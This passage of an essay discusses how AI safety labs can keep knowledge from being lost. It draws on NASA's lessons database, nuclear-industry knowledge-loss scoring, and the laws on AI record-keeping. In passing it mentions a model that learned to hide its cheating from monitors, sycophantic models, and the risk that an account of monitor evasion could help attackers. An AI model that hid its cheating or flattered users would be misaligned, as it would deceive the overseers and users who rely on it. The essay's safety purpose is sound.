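Search tools can't find what people never recorded. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, says that in his day knowledge passed from person to person and "now a lot of it is gone". He and his colleagues were too busy with the tests to preserve it.

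A frontier lab could build something like Terrier more cheaply, since its documents are already digital. Keeping each experiment's report together with its code, logs and model weights would be harder.

### NASA's lessons-learned database

Lessons-learned databases are meant to stop people from repeating mistakes. NASA has had one online since 1994, and auditors have examined it twice.

The first audit, GAO's *NASA*, appeared in 2002. Most managers in its survey could not name a lesson that had helped their project. NASA required managers to share lessons regularly, but only 23 per cent had ever entered one in the agency's lessons database, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). Managers were busy, found it hard to search, and did not like discussing mistakes.

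NASA accepted the auditors' recommendations and improved the database's search function. Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 recent space projects. Sixteen had used the database and 12 had contributed to it. Managers still described it as outdated, hard to use and irrelevant to their projects.

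More money did not produce more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five. Some of Glenn's money paid for agency-wide work, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In 2007 NASA had also stopped requiring managers to submit lessons throughout a project and let them wait until the end, when people have forgotten details and are moving to other jobs.

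The inspector general questioned whether spending $782,000 a year on the database was prudent. NASA's chief engineer thought it was worthwhile, and he could be right, since a lesson that saved one spacecraft would pay for many years of the database. Neither audit measured how many failures the database had prevented, but both show that requiring people to contribute achieves little if nobody enforces the requirement and contributors get nothing useful back.

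Six of NASA's ten centres did not link their lessons to the engineering standards that staff used every day. This is probably the easiest fault for AI safety teams to avoid. A lab that has released a model that flatters users can add a sycophancy test to its launch process, so that engineers encounter the lesson even if they never look for it.

### Written reasons and failed attempts

A short record of why a safeguard exists can stop a successor from removing it by mistake, and a record of failures can keep people from repeating them. The team designing the new warhead at Los Alamos documents its decisions for this purpose. Its engineers expect the next project to go faster as a result, but that project has not begun, so the benefit is untested.

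Direct evidence for this measure is limited. The ambulance study only suggests that written records help, and in the wheel experiment written theories did not help. A good record should therefore include the evidence for an explanation and how confident its author was. For the rule that monitors stay out of the training signal, the record might describe the experiment in which a model learned to hide its cheating, list the alternatives that failed, and specify what result would justify changing the rule.

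Experts often do not know what to write down, so interviews can help. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) lists questions to use, including what people learned the hard way and what they would tell a successor if they had only one day left. Kosilov's *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2011) reproduces an earlier version of the list, which also includes a question about which signs look like a fault but are routine. An AI safety team could put that question to its evaluators almost unchanged.

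Some experts will not want to answer. The IAEA warns that they may regard their knowledge as their own property, fear losing their jobs if they share it, or believe they know nothing worth passing on. Otherwise, this measure takes little effort, since an hour of writing after each important decision would be far less work than a new round of experiments.

### Independent teams that repeat the work

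When a second team repeats work using only the written record, it soon finds out what the record is missing. The cancer experiments and the machine-learning papers are strong evidence of this. There is less evidence that repeating work preserves skill, though a second team that succeeds has at least learned the method.

Repeating a method also helps when nobody fully understands it. NNSA would have been much better off discovering the role of Fogbank's impurity while the original staff still worked there. A safety team could similarly ask colleagues to repeat a training method on a different model, which might reveal a condition the original team never noticed.

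In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. This gave each company an outside assessment of its models, but neither tried to reproduce the other's tests.

Within one lab, a second team could repeat an important evaluation every few months and write down every question it had to ask the first team. The answers would then go into the instructions. Both teams could also judge the same transcripts separately and compare which attempts they counted as cheating. Frequent disagreement would show that the evaluation relies on judgement the instructions don't explain, though agreement would not prove the teams right.

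The main drawback is duplicated work. The cancer project completed only about a quarter of its planned experiments, so a lab should repeat the few tests that its launch decisions depend on most.

### Scoring who may leave and who is hard to replace

Most of these measures compete for the same experts' time. The nuclear industry uses a scoring system, developed by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), to decide whose knowledge to protect first. *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006) reports that about 35 per cent of staff had retired in six years and that as many again would soon be eligible to retire. The South African electricity company Eskom still uses the method in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

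Managers give each person two scores from 1 to 5, which the IAEA defines roughly as follows.

| Score | When the person is likely to leave | How hard the person is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; 3–5 years to train a successor |
| 4 | In the third year | Critical knowledge with some documents or others who share it; 2–4 years |
| 3 | In the fourth year | Important knowledge that others have or documents cover; 1–2 years |
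| 2 | In the fifth year | Up-to-date procedures cover the work; under a year |
| 1 | In the sixth year or later | Common skills; easy to hire |

They then multiply the two ratings. A product of 20 or more calls for immediate action, including a written plan for passing on the knowledge. A product of 16 to 19 calls for a staffing plan, and 10 to 15 for looking ahead to how the job will be filled. Lower scores only need to be noted. Senior managers review the scores together because supervisors tend to rate their best performers as irreplaceable. A very good engineer should not get a 5 if two colleagues know the same things.

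The next table applies the method to three invented jobs in AI safety.

| Role | Leaving | Replacing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who alone can interpret the sabotage tests and plans to leave in nine months | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Engineer who runs a well-documented monitoring system and plans to change teams this year | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Researcher who alone remembers why the lab chose its training safeguards and has no plans to leave | 1 | 5 | 5 |

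The evaluator comes first. A lab might have a newcomer shadow her on every remaining case, then judge new cases alone while she can still correct mistakes. For the engineer, up-to-date instructions and a trained deputy may be enough.

The low score for the researcher looks wrong. TVA could estimate when people would retire, but an AI researcher with no plans to leave may get a better offer next month or lose their job. Suppose the researcher has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year and a successor would need four years of training. The chance of leaving within three years is 49 per cent, so the expected loss is about two years of training (0.49 × 4). The engineer is almost certain to move, but a successor needs only about a year and a half of training, so the expected loss is about that much. The researcher is therefore the bigger risk over the three years, although the engineer's score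 is three times as high.

The IAEA partly corrects for this by advising a retention plan for everyone who scores 5 for difficulty of replacement. In TVA's 2007 results, which Kosilov presents, 48 of about 11,800 positions involved unique knowledge. The correction matters for 30 of them, which had totals of only 5 because they had the lowest score for leaving. AI labs should probably score difficulty of replacement alone, and use the likely departure date only to decide how soon to start each plan.

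The method usefully narrows the problem. Only 12 positions at TVA scored 20 or more in 2007, down from 41 a year earlier, though the drop could reflect departures or revised scores as well as successful plans.

TVA's programme won awards, and other companies copied it. However, an independent check, the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006), found no information on retention plans for 18 of the 41 urgent positions, all of them outside the nuclear division. The nuclear division had not finished its plans either. In 2005, 64 per cent of retiring employees left earlier than TVA had expected, partly because some were uneasy about how managers would use the retirement dates they gave.

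The IAEA itself says that "implementation is often a weak point". It suggests judging a programme by measures such as the number of interviews held and whether managers have carried out more than 80 per cent of their plans. Neither measure shows whether a successor can do the job. TVA's nuclear group replaced about 74 per cent of its staff between 1999 and 2009 and kept operating. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how the group would have managed without the scores.

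### What the law requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how they trained and tested a model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, which commits signatories to keeping model documentation for ten years after release and records of serious incidents for at least five years. Signatories that develop the most capable models also commit to tracking key decisions about risk, which comes closer to preserving the reasons behind decisions than most record-keeping rules do.

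California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to justify any important change to it within 30 days. A company may remove trade secrets or security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required companies to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. New York has since amended the law to follow California's more closely, and the amended version appears to drop this requirement. That is a pity, because it was the only one of these rules that required records to be usable by other people.

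A company could obey all these laws and still lose the skill. It could store ten years of evaluation reports after everyone who understood them had left, much as Los Alamos kept a bomb manual that nobody remembered. The laws mainly help regulators check what a company did. A regulator could also try to preserve skill by occasionally asking a company's current staff to rerun an old test from the file and explain the result.

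### The costs of wider sharing

Knowledge is less likely to be lost when several organisations have it, but some safety knowledge is dangerous to spread. A detailed account of how a model evades monitoring could help someone evade that monitoring. Attackers could use a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards until the developer fixes the safeguards. Published tests can also end up in training data.

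Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold safety knowledge, though sometimes a reasonable one. A full description of a safety method may reveal how a company trains its models, and companies may invest less in research that competitors can copy immediately. But companies also have a reason to hide embarrassing failures, and outsiders cannot easily tell why a company is withholding something.

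Los Alamos shares knowledge beyond a single team without publishing everything. More than 4,000 employees have taken its introductory course on nuclear weapons, part of which is classified. The Terrier tool was harder to build because it had to let people open only the files they had permission to see. AI companies have no shared system of security clearances, but members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

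How much to share depends on the kind of knowledge. The reasons for safeguards and general descriptions of failed methods usually help defenders more than attackers, so the case for publishing them is strong. Working attacks and unused test questions should stay within a small group drawn from more than one team, and preferably more than one organisation. Otherwise one round of dismissals could remove everyone who knows them.

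### Ranking the measures

The ranking below reflects how good the evidence is that each measure preserves usable knowledge.

| Rank | Measure | Mainly protects against | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apprenticeship | Unwritten skill, too few learners | Comparisons of learners with and without good teachers | Experts' time |
| 2 | Independent repetition | Incomplete records, methods nobody understands | Large projects that exposed missing details | Duplicated work |
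| 3 | Regular practice | Disuse | Studies of forgetting; Ise is only suggestive | Staff time and test models |
| 4 | Searchable archives | Staff turnover, closures | Cases of later use, mostly from the archive's owner | Storage and indexing |
| 5 | Written reasons and failures | Removing safeguards by mistake | Plausible, with few direct tests | A little of everyone's time |
| 6 | Knowledge-loss scoring | Predictable departures | Wide use, but no data on results | Managers' time |
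| 7 | Lessons-learned database alone | Repeated mistakes | Two audits that found little use | Upkeep and staff time |

The order of the middle ranks is debatable, because studies of forgetting show that disuse does harm but not how much practice is needed to prevent it. A lab with little time to spare might also start lower down the list. The evidence for writing down the reasons for safeguards is weak, but doing so takes so little time that preventing one serious mistake would justify it. Apprenticeship takes much more time, and a lab has to begin it while the experts are still there.
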